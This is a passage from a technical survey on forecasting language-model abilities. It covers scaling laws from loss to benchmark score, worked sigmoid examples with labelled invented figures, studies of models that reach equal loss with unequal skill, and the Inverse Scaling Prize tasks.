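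This method requires knowing which mechanism to watch, and nobody has a list of the mechanisms behind a frontier model's abilities. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) looked for more general signs in the internal representations of Pythia models. It found an early sign for one hard task but none for seven standard benchmarks, which were easy for the larger models.

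Finetuning can also give early warning of a new ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) shows that weaker models can score above chance on GSM8K when they are trained directly on it than when they are only prompted, and that training on more examples extends this to still weaker models. A model that scores at chance may therefore be close to being able to do the task.

### Measurement, learning and whole answers

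We can separate the effects of measurement from those of learning by scoring the same outputs more finely. The GPT-3 arithmetic results are largely due to measurement, because the smaller models were already getting more digits right as they grew. On Du and colleagues' exams and Daniels and colleagues' recall task, a continuous score also stayed flat, so the models had yet to learn something the task required. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in how scores change with scale.

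If weaker models steadily earn more partial credit, forecasters can use that progress to help predict when models will start to get whole answers right. If partial credit stays flat too, they have to rely on signs inside the model, extra training or the thresholds of similar models.

The distinction matters less to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A bookkeeper can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In the table of invented adding models, halving the loss per digit twice raises the share of correct totals from 2% to 37%. A model that suddenly learned to carry could produce the same rise. Developers usually leave large gaps in training compute between the models they release, so either change could happen from one release to the next. The bookkeeper would then see a tool that almost never worked become one whose totals are worth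 checking.

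## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to know how the finished model will score on benchmarks, but a forecast of its loss doesn't provide this. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional approach as predicting loss from compute, then predicting scores from loss.

### From compute to loss to score

1. Train a series of small models and fit a scaling law to their losses. The loss may be the general loss on held-out text, or the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions.
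2. Plot the small models' scores against their losses, usually including checkpoints saved during training, and fit a curve.
3. Put the large model's compute into the scaling law to get its loss, then put that loss into the curve to get its score.

The curve in the second step is often a sigmoid:

$$\text{score}(L)=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the difference between that and the highest possible score, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. Another option is to model the error rate as an exponential, ε − *c*·e^(−γ*L*). At high loss the error rate stays near ε, the rate from guessing, and it falls faster and faster as the loss drops. This curve doesn't level off at low loss, so it can't describe a model approaching a perfect score.

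Suppose a developer's small runs give these invented formulas for a test with four options per question:

$$L(C)=1.80+0.60\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.15},\qquad \text{score}(L)=25+\frac{75}{1+e^{\,15(L-2.10)}}$$

The last two columns of the table give the score if the scaling law was too optimistic about the loss.

| Compute (operations) | Predicted loss (nats) | Predicted score | Score if the true loss is 0.02 higher | Score if it is 0.15 higher |
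|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.400 | 25.8% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| 10²¹ | 2.225 | 35.0% | 32.7% | 26.2% |
| 10²² | 2.101 | 62.3% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| 10²³ | 2.013 | 84.0% | 79.9% | 46.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.951 | 92.8% | 90.6% | 62.3% |

An error of 0.02 nats is about 1% of the loss. It hardly matters for the smallest model, takes 5.6 points off the score at 10²² operations, and takes off 2.2 points at 10²⁴. For a small error Δ*L* in the loss, the error in the score is about

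$$\Delta\,\text{score}\approx -\,a\,k\,s(1-s)\,\Delta L$$

where *s* is how far the model has climbed from guessing to the top, as a fraction. This is largest at the halfway point, where each 0.01 nats of error costs 2.8 points.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares loss forecasts for Delphi, an open series of models built for testing scaling laws. On seven large runs, with up to 333 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting, the Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, and a DeepMind-style formula was off by 0.149. Uncertainty about the loss floor can cause such errors. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, separate fits, each using 128 runs at four small sizes, gave similar predictions near the data but different ones farther away.

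The second step can also fail. If the developer had used no more than 10²⁰ operations to train any model, every model would score within a point of chance. A sigmoid with its halfway point at a loss of 1.90 would fit those scores about as well as one with its halfway point at 2.10, but it would predict a score of 29% at 10²² operations instead of 62%.

### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI made the best-known early forecasts, for GPT-4. Its technical report describes predicting the model's final loss on an internal body of code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The HumanEval forecast went directly from compute to score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model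 Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method as a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate. OpenAI noted that models could get worse at individual problems while the average improved smoothly.

In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three corpora. They used the exponential formula to predict a large model's error rate averaged over many tasks. An average is easier to forecast than a single score because the tasks' oddities partly cancel out. In its Llama 3 report, from the same year, Meta forecast accuracy on a single benchmark, ARC Challenge. It used compute to predict the loss on the correct answers, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. Meta reported that the method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the final score.

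In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared existing models from different developers and found that benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text better.

In the most detailed of these studies, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models on individual benchmarks. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the targets, and the larger target took about 200 times the compute of the largest small model.

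For the first step, they fitted DeepMind's formula to the loss on correct answers, measured in bits per byte. For the second, they fitted a sigmoid for each benchmark to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with a perfect score at zero loss to constrain the upper part of the curve, which the small models were too weak to reach.

On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, where the relative error was about 17%. Most of the error on ARC Challenge and ARC-Easy came from the first step, predicting the loss. On ARC-Easy, the predicted loss of the 13-billion-parameter model was 16% off. Using the loss on C4 web text as the intermediate step cut the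 ARC Challenge error for the smaller target to 1.4%, but it made the MMLU forecast worse.

Bhagia and colleagues improved these results by leaving out BoolQ and Winogrande, two benchmarks with noisier losses and scores. It also helped that they scored each multiple-choice question by the full answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Models with fewer than several billion parameters usually can't answer by choosing a letter, as in an ordinary exam, so the small models would have scored close to chance in that format.

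### Forecasts since 2025

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, predicted benchmark scores from a general validation loss, using a straight line. They trained 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters and kept only the checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. Across six benchmarks, their forecasts were within 5% of the true score for a 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one. These were short extrapolations, to about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest of the 12 models.

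They argue that loss is a necessary intermediate step because models trained with the same compute can score differently, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. Using loss also lets one training run supply many data points for the second step, because even a half-trained model has a valid pair of loss and score.

Average loss stopped predicting benchmark scores when Chen and colleagues varied the share of code in the training data. More code can lower the loss on code and raise it on prose, leaving the average unchanged while the model's abilities shift. Chen and colleagues instead measured the loss on each domain separately and used a small neural network to predict the score from these losses. Most of their forecasts were within 10%.

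Other papers also predict benchmark scores from more than a single average loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 validation sets to predict scores accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict scores from a model's past scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. It argues against two assumptions in the usual second step: that the average loss is enough to predict every task, and that the curve is a sigmoid.

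### The 39% result

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined Gadre's models on each of the 46 tasks separately. They counted a task as predictable if its score improved smoothly and formed a straight line against loss, after a simple transformation such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

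They also found that a change in the validation text could reverse a comparison between training corpora. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code:

| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Both corpora give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
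| CoQA (questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns use the same models and scores. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly, but this has little to do with how well the model follows a story. In a plot of HellaSwag score against loss on code, the model's score therefore seems high for its loss.

The trend also depends on how the experiment is set up. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with a second team's on ten shared tasks and found clearly different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's models but improved steadily in the second team's. The two teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second team's models, apparently because those models' losses covered too narrow a range.

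The 39% figure comes from one collection of fairly small models and one list of tasks, many of them too hard for such models, so it isn't the chance that a forecast of some other benchmark will succeed. The definition is also strict, because it counts a score that stays flat and then rises along a sigmoid as unpredictable. Nobody can extrapolate the rise from the flat part, but a developer with slightly larger models might be able to forecast the rest of it.

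### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, replied that scores are predictable if we leave out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and scored them on 12 well-known benchmarks. At a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *C* is the training compute and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. Suppose that *Q* is 10% and α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.63, so *Q* goes from 10% to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%, with the largest gains in the middle.

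They fitted several methods to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the fitted runs' scores that each curve accounts for.

| Method | Average error on the larger runs | R² on the runs used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, straight from compute | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Power law with a bend, straight from compute | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
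| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to score | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two steps, with a sigmoid from loss to score | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second step magnifying mistakes in the first, as happens in the worked example. Some of the error may also come from the choice of curve, because on average the two-step curves fitted even the small runs less well.

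Earlier comparisons had favoured two-step forecasts over direct ones. Bhagia and colleagues' direct forecasts were off by more than 30 points on average, and Chen and colleagues also found direct forecasts worse. But Chen's direct formula was a plain power law for the score, which can't follow an S-shape, so a better formula might have reversed the result. Bhagia's small models trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter and the target models on several hundred, and compute alone can't distinguish a small model trained for a long time from a larger one trained briefly. A direct formula from Krajewski and colleagues with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs.

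If a developer keeps the recipe fixed and only increases the budget, fitting scores directly to compute is better because fewer steps can introduce error. Predicting from loss is better when the small and large models differ in training length, or when there are few small runs, because loss provides information that compute doesn't.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The 39% result and Apple's reply are mostly about different questions. Lourie and colleagues asked how many tasks on a long list follow a simple trend, while Krajewski and colleagues asked whether popular benchmarks follow one after models have begun to succeed at them. When fitting the direct power law, Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat stretch that made many of the 46 tasks look irregular. They also trained larger models, and their main data mixture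 included mathematics and code.

They agree that the training data matters. When Apple's team trained on C4 alone, general question-answering scores still improved predictably, but mathematics and code scores stayed at chance. They also say that extrapolation is reliable only above an amount of compute that differs by task. A developer can't know that amount in advance for a new benchmark, so successful predictions on 12 popular tests don't refute the warning about other tests.

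The remaining disagreement is about tasks where scores fall or fluctuate as loss improves. A formula that always rises with compute can't fit those scores, and Apple's benchmarks included no clear example of such a task.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Safety teams would most like to forecast abilities that small models lack entirely, but both kinds of fit work poorly for these. The Delphi team tried to solve this problem by fitting the sigmoid from loss to scores on other developers' stronger models, because its own small ones were near chance on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the release page for one of the models, reports that the team published its forecast for the largest run in advance and predicted the loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. In the worked example, an error of that size would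 move the score by about one point at the steepest part of the curve.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested this approach on GSM8K. When they fitted both steps to Delphi's small models alone, the forecast was almost flat at zero, and it missed by 16 to 24 points. With outside models the sigmoid fitted well, but the largest Delphi model was close to its steepest point, so small errors in predicted loss again became large errors in score. A company training the strongest model in the world would also have no stronger outside models to borrow.

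One method makes the test easier until small models can pass some of it. Researchers give a model part of a worked solution, or blend its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution, and vary the amount of help, *H*. This reveals differences between weak models that all score zero without help, because the slightly better ones need smaller hints. Accuracy follows a sigmoid in a weighted sum of *H* and the logarithm of compute, so adding a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. After fitting the curve, the researchers set *H* to zero to forecast how a large model will score without help.

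Hinted scores from models trained on at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained on 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The sigmoid is a weak baseline, since it often had to extrapolate from near-zero scores.

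When the hint was simply the right answer, given some of the time, all the models that scored zero unaided improved by the same amount, so the forecast was useless. Chance differences between training runs also affected the result. The blended predictions had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most compute levels, and 10.2 points when they used only one run at each. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every question, which is hard to get for problems that no existing model or available expert can solve.

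### Correlation across models

Forecasts within one series of models are better evidence of how loss relates to benchmark scores than comparisons between unrelated models. The models in Yuzhen Huang's study that compressed text best were generally also larger and trained on more data, and developers may have chosen that data with benchmarks in mind. Any of these factors could raise scores as well as lower loss. A straight line fitted to such models helps predict the score of another model built in much the same way, but it doesn't show that lowering the loss by some other means would raise the score. *Small-Scale Experiments* accepts loss as a guide to ability when the training data stays fixed, but warns that it stops being one when the data changes.

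Testing models of widely varying ability can also make the correlation look more useful than it is. If the weakest model scores 20% and the strongest 90%, loss may rank the whole group well but be a poor guide to which of two similar models is better. van Adrichem and colleagues used loss on worked solutions to rank seven models that all scored under 1% on AIME, a hard mathematics exam. The agreement with the true ranking was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For another seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it was −0.05. This was a severe test because the models were nearly indistinguishable, but people often run benchmarks to choose between similar models.

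Easy benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Once most models score above 95%, a better model can score only slightly higher, and mislabelled questions may keep even a perfect model below 100%. Scores then barely rise as loss falls, even if models are still gaining ability. Forecast errors also shrink, because a guess of "about 95%" will be close for every new model. A forecast error of 2 points is therefore much more impressive on a test where scores are climbing from 30% to 80% than on one where they have levelled off.

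## Models with equal loss and unequal skill

Researchers can test whether lower loss itself makes a model more capable by holding the loss nearly fixed, changing something else about the training, and seeing whether skill changes.

Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in skill at a particular task. Suppose one in ten tokens of a text is a step in a calculation. Model A has a loss of 1.0 nats on those steps and 2.0 on everything else, while model B has a loss of 1.9 on both. Both average 1.9 nats, but A typically gives the correct step a probability of 37% and B only 15%.

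### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences in skill even between models that predicted text almost as well as possible. They trained networks to fill in missing words in artificial text, some of it generated from a random grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss, 3.196. They trained a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from each network's internal representations.

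| Source of the representations | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with an extra training goal that discouraged transfer to other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The exact probabilities of the missing words | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor in the last row did worst, because a simple classifier could not easily recover the grammar from a list of probabilities. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

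Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness. A network is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a standard training algorithm drifts toward such regions. In their experiments, flatter networks did better on the new tasks.

All these networks would fill in the blanks almost identically, so they differed mainly in how useful their representations were for learning other tasks. The result shows that models with equal loss can differ in skill after further training. It doesn't show how often this happens with real text, where reaching the lowest possible loss is not yet practical.

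### Converting loss from one corpus to another

For ordinary language models, a natural place to start is the relation between losses on different texts. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six corpora, from educational web pages to pure code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different corpora, and found that

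$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0-E_0)^{\kappa}+E_1$$

Here *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the losses of the first and second models, each on its own corpus, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the two floors. *K* and κ are fitted constants. Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so halving the reducible loss on one corpus corresponds to a cut of between 46% and 54% on the other.

The formula can save a developer many training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a scaling law to a full set of 88 runs on one corpus, then used the formula and eight runs on another corpus to convert it into a law for that second corpus. The converted law explained about 99% of the variation in loss on the new corpus. A law fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the corpus.

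A similar formula relates one model's losses on two corpora. Its floor is the loss that an ideal model trained on the first corpus would reach on the second, which can be much higher than the floor for a model trained on the second. For models trained on web pages with little code, further improvement on web text brought less and less improvement on code. Two models with the same loss on web pages can therefore differ widely in how well they predict code.

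In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which training choices change these curves. They compared models that differed in one choice and checked whether both fell on the same curve of loss on one text against loss on another. For benchmarks, they used the loss on the correct answers.

| What they changed | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|
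| Training corpus | Large |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Design (Llama or GPT transformers, or Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention) | Small |
| Model size, context length, learning rate and its schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

Even two nearly identical versions of GPT-2's tokenizer gave different curves, apparently because only one marked where texts begin and end.

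On this evidence, if two models are trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, their loss on general text largely determines their loss on benchmark answers. But benchmark scores also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. On ARC Challenge, the Mamba models followed the curve relating the two losses but never scored above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested only two values of weight decay, and the models they trained themselves were small, with at most 420 million parameters.

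### Weight decay and fine-tuning

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. Developers choose its strength, usually 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained groups of models that differed only in weight decay strength, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, medicine and other subjects.

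| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

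The last group is the clearest case. The models trained with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but the two with higher loss were noticeably better after fine-tuning. The largest gap in loss, 0.098 nats, is substantial, since the refitted DeepMind formula predicts that raising compute a hundredfold to reach Chinchilla's level lowers loss by only about twice as much, though on a different corpus.

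Han and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the representations of models trained with higher weight decay. These models also overfitted their training data less. Either effect might make fine-tuning easier, but the experiments don't establish which one matters.

Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning. A weight decay of 10 made pretraining much worse. Each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues suggest that in very large models with long training runs, lower loss may help more than being easier to fine-tune.

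These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who saw no effect from weight decay but compared only values of 0.033 and 0.1 and did not fine-tune their models.

### Deep and wide networks

Differences can also appear before any fine-tuning. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens at ByteDance. One had 512 layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. The other had 128 layers, each twice as wide, and reached a clearly lower training loss.

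| Test | Deep model (higher loss) | Wide model (lower loss) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Average of 14 tests | 52.3 | 52.2 |

The wide model was better at continuing passages, which is close to what the loss measures, and worse at mathematics and exams. The deep model differed in learning rate as well as depth, with a peak rate twice as high. A deep model trained at the wide model's learning rate averaged 49.4 and scored 31.1 on GSM8K, below the wide model on both. The comparison therefore shows that a lower loss need not bring a higher average score, but it does not show that depth helps with reasoning in a way that loss misses.

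A second comparison, with depth and learning rate held equal, set a standard network against KEEL, Chen and Wei's design that changes how each layer's output is combined with its input and rescaled. At the lowest of three learning rates, the standard network had a slightly lower training loss, but KEEL averaged 50.5 on the tests and the standard network 49.5. KEEL scored 4.6 points higher on a test of common sense and 2.3 higher on MMLU, but barely higher on GSM8K. Without repeated runs, an average difference of one point is only modest evidence.

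The choice of optimizer may matter too. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimizer that reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard one it builds on, but gives better benchmark results in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

### Runs that fall on one curve

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis got the opposite result in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion distinct tokens. In some runs they used each token once, in others they repeated the text many times, and in others they added paraphrases from a small language model, which rewrote documents as questions, tables or other formats.

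Qin and colleagues plotted mean accuracy on five language tests against validation loss in bits per byte, and all the runs fell on a single curve. Models this small score close to chance on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, but their average loss on the correct answers also followed a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts ability regardless of how the model was trained.

That conclusion is too broad, because they held fixed several things that changed in the other experiments:

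| | In the runs on one curve | In experiments that found differences |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | One corpus, Dolma-3, and paraphrases of it | Different corpora (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) |
| Network design | OLMo 3 throughout | Deep, wide and KEEL networks (Chen and Wei) |
| Weight decay | Tuned for the lowest validation loss | Raised beyond that value (Han and colleagues) |
| When they tested skill | Straight after pretraining | After fine-tuning (Han and colleagues) |

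Averaging scores also hides some differences. Chen and Wei's deep and wide models had almost identical averages despite a gap of nearly three points on GSM8K. On a plot that covers a fortyfold range of model sizes, models can appear to fall close to a single curve even if those at the same loss differ by a point or two.

Still, the result is strong evidence that loss predicts skill within those limits. Repeating text and paraphrasing it are very different ways to use extra compute, yet neither made models more or less skilled than their loss predicted. Du and colleagues' models of three sizes also followed a single curve of score against loss on each benchmark when the data and tokenizer stayed the same.

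### Weighting the tokens

If the average loss mixes useful tokens with irrelevant ones, a weighted average might track skill better. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on different proportions of the same data sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, so compute alone was not enough to predict skill.

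They then replaced the average loss with

$$C=-\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i w_i\,\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where *N_c* is the number of characters in the text and *w_i* is the weight of token *i*. To find the weights for a benchmark, they repeated three steps:

1. A small language model with an added scoring layer assigns a weight to every token in the text.
2. A fitting program finds the sigmoid that best converts *C* into the known benchmark scores of many models.
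3. A training algorithm adjusts the scoring layer to reduce the remaining errors.

The text consisted of only 550 examples, most taken from the benchmarks. Ge and colleagues took more than 50 open models, fitted the weights to smaller ones, and tested the predictions on larger ones. The table gives their mean squared errors as typical errors in points.

| Benchmark | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
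|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| C-Eval | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese academic subjects) | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Weighting cut the error by more than 60% on five of the six benchmarks. The sixth, HellaSwag, is the most like ordinary text prediction. Loss on the correct answers alone did worse than the plain average on every benchmark. Ge and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' training data.

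In the BBH text, the largest weights fell on tokens that required reasoning, such as the colour of the ball a player holds after several swaps. This supports the idea that a few tokens carry most of the information about a skill. But the weights come from benchmark scores, and each benchmark needs its own set, so the method can't reveal a skill that nobody has tested.

The forecasting network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses individual token probabilities instead of averaging them into a single loss. Given 256,000 of these probabilities and a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of training, it predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. The usual method, which fits a sigmoid from loss to score, had an error of 3.6 points even with the true later loss as input.

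The paper also tested versions of the network with less information. These are the averages for the ten benchmarks it lists separately, counting MMLU as one:

| Information used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| True later loss, with a sigmoid | 3.6 |
| Past scores and average token probability | 2.8 |
| Past scores only | 2.1 |
| Past scores and 256,000 separate token probabilities | 1.8 |

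Most of the improvement in the forecasts came from the model's past scores. Adding the separate token probabilities reduced the error by about another 15%, while adding only their average made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten benchmarks. Token losses therefore contain information about skill that is lost in the average, but the earlier scores of a model already in training are more useful.

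### When losses can be compared

When models share a training corpus and a similar recipe, a clearly lower average loss is good evidence of greater average skill, because the losses on different kinds of token tend to fall together. It is weaker evidence of a better score on any single benchmark. The losses should be measured on the same held-out text, and in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ.

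Small gaps in loss are less informative. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in validation loss, but their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, and neither was consistently better across seven tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven models trained on altered versions of their text. All seven beat the baseline on average accuracy, but the one with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. Those models had 150 million parameters, and half of the ten tests first tried could not distinguish between them.

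Loss is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers. Their training data usually differ, so a lower loss may mean only that a model's training data was more like the test text. The sigmoids in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* had about four times as much error on model families they weren't fitted to as on new runs of a family they were fitted to.

Loss can also be a poor guide to choosing a base model for further training, since the model with the lowest loss may not adapt best. A developer could test this by fine-tuning each candidate briefly and comparing the results.

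## Tasks on which lower loss brings worse answers

A model with lower loss can be worse at a task than one with higher loss. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases where performance gets worse as models grow or as their loss falls. These cases test the assumption behind most forecasts that better prediction brings better answers.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find these tasks. Each entry consisted of at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and charts showing that larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. The organisers then ran each entry on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They judged entries on criteria including the strength of the decline, how many model families showed it, and the task's importance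 and novelty.

They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. Without that check, an entrant could have produced inverse scaling by swapping the "true" and "false" labels on an easy quiz.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second prize or grand prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that its failure would cause harm in real use. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four proposed causes:

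| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Memo Trap: end a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | No |
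| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | NeQA: a beagle is *not* a type of (A) dog, (B) pigeon | A |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Hindsight Neglect: was it right to take this bet? | Judging by whether the bet won |

Some of the declines are weak evidence about skill. In the Modus Tollens task, the correct answer to every question is "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. This pattern would appear if small models tended to answer "Yes" whatever the question and larger ones tended to answer "No".

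### A bet that lost

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt gives ten bets, each correctly labeled as worth taking or not, then asks about an eleventh. A bet is worth taking if its expected value is positive, meaning it would make money on average. In the ten examples, every good bet happened to win and every bad one lost. In the eleventh, either a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

The first two bets in this table come from the contest's sample prompt. The third is invented, and the fourth is the sample prompt's final question.

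| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Verdict by expected value | Verdict by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| 70% chance of winning $250, 30% of losing $5 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% chance of winning $100, 20% of losing $50 | +$70.00 | Lost $50 | **Yes** | No |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | **No** | Yes |

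The third bet was a good one, since its expected value was 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $50 = $70, and losing it was bad luck. But judging by expected value and judging by outcome both explain every verdict in the ten examples the model has read. Judging by outcome is much easier because it only requires identifying whether the person won or lost, with no multiplication.

A weak model learns neither rule and answers at random, so it scores about 50%. A model that is better at matching patterns learns the easy rule and applies it consistently, so it gets nearly every final question wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that scores started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. An even better model might calculate the expected value, or correctly treat "the right decision" as independent of luck, and score well.

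### Repeating what people say

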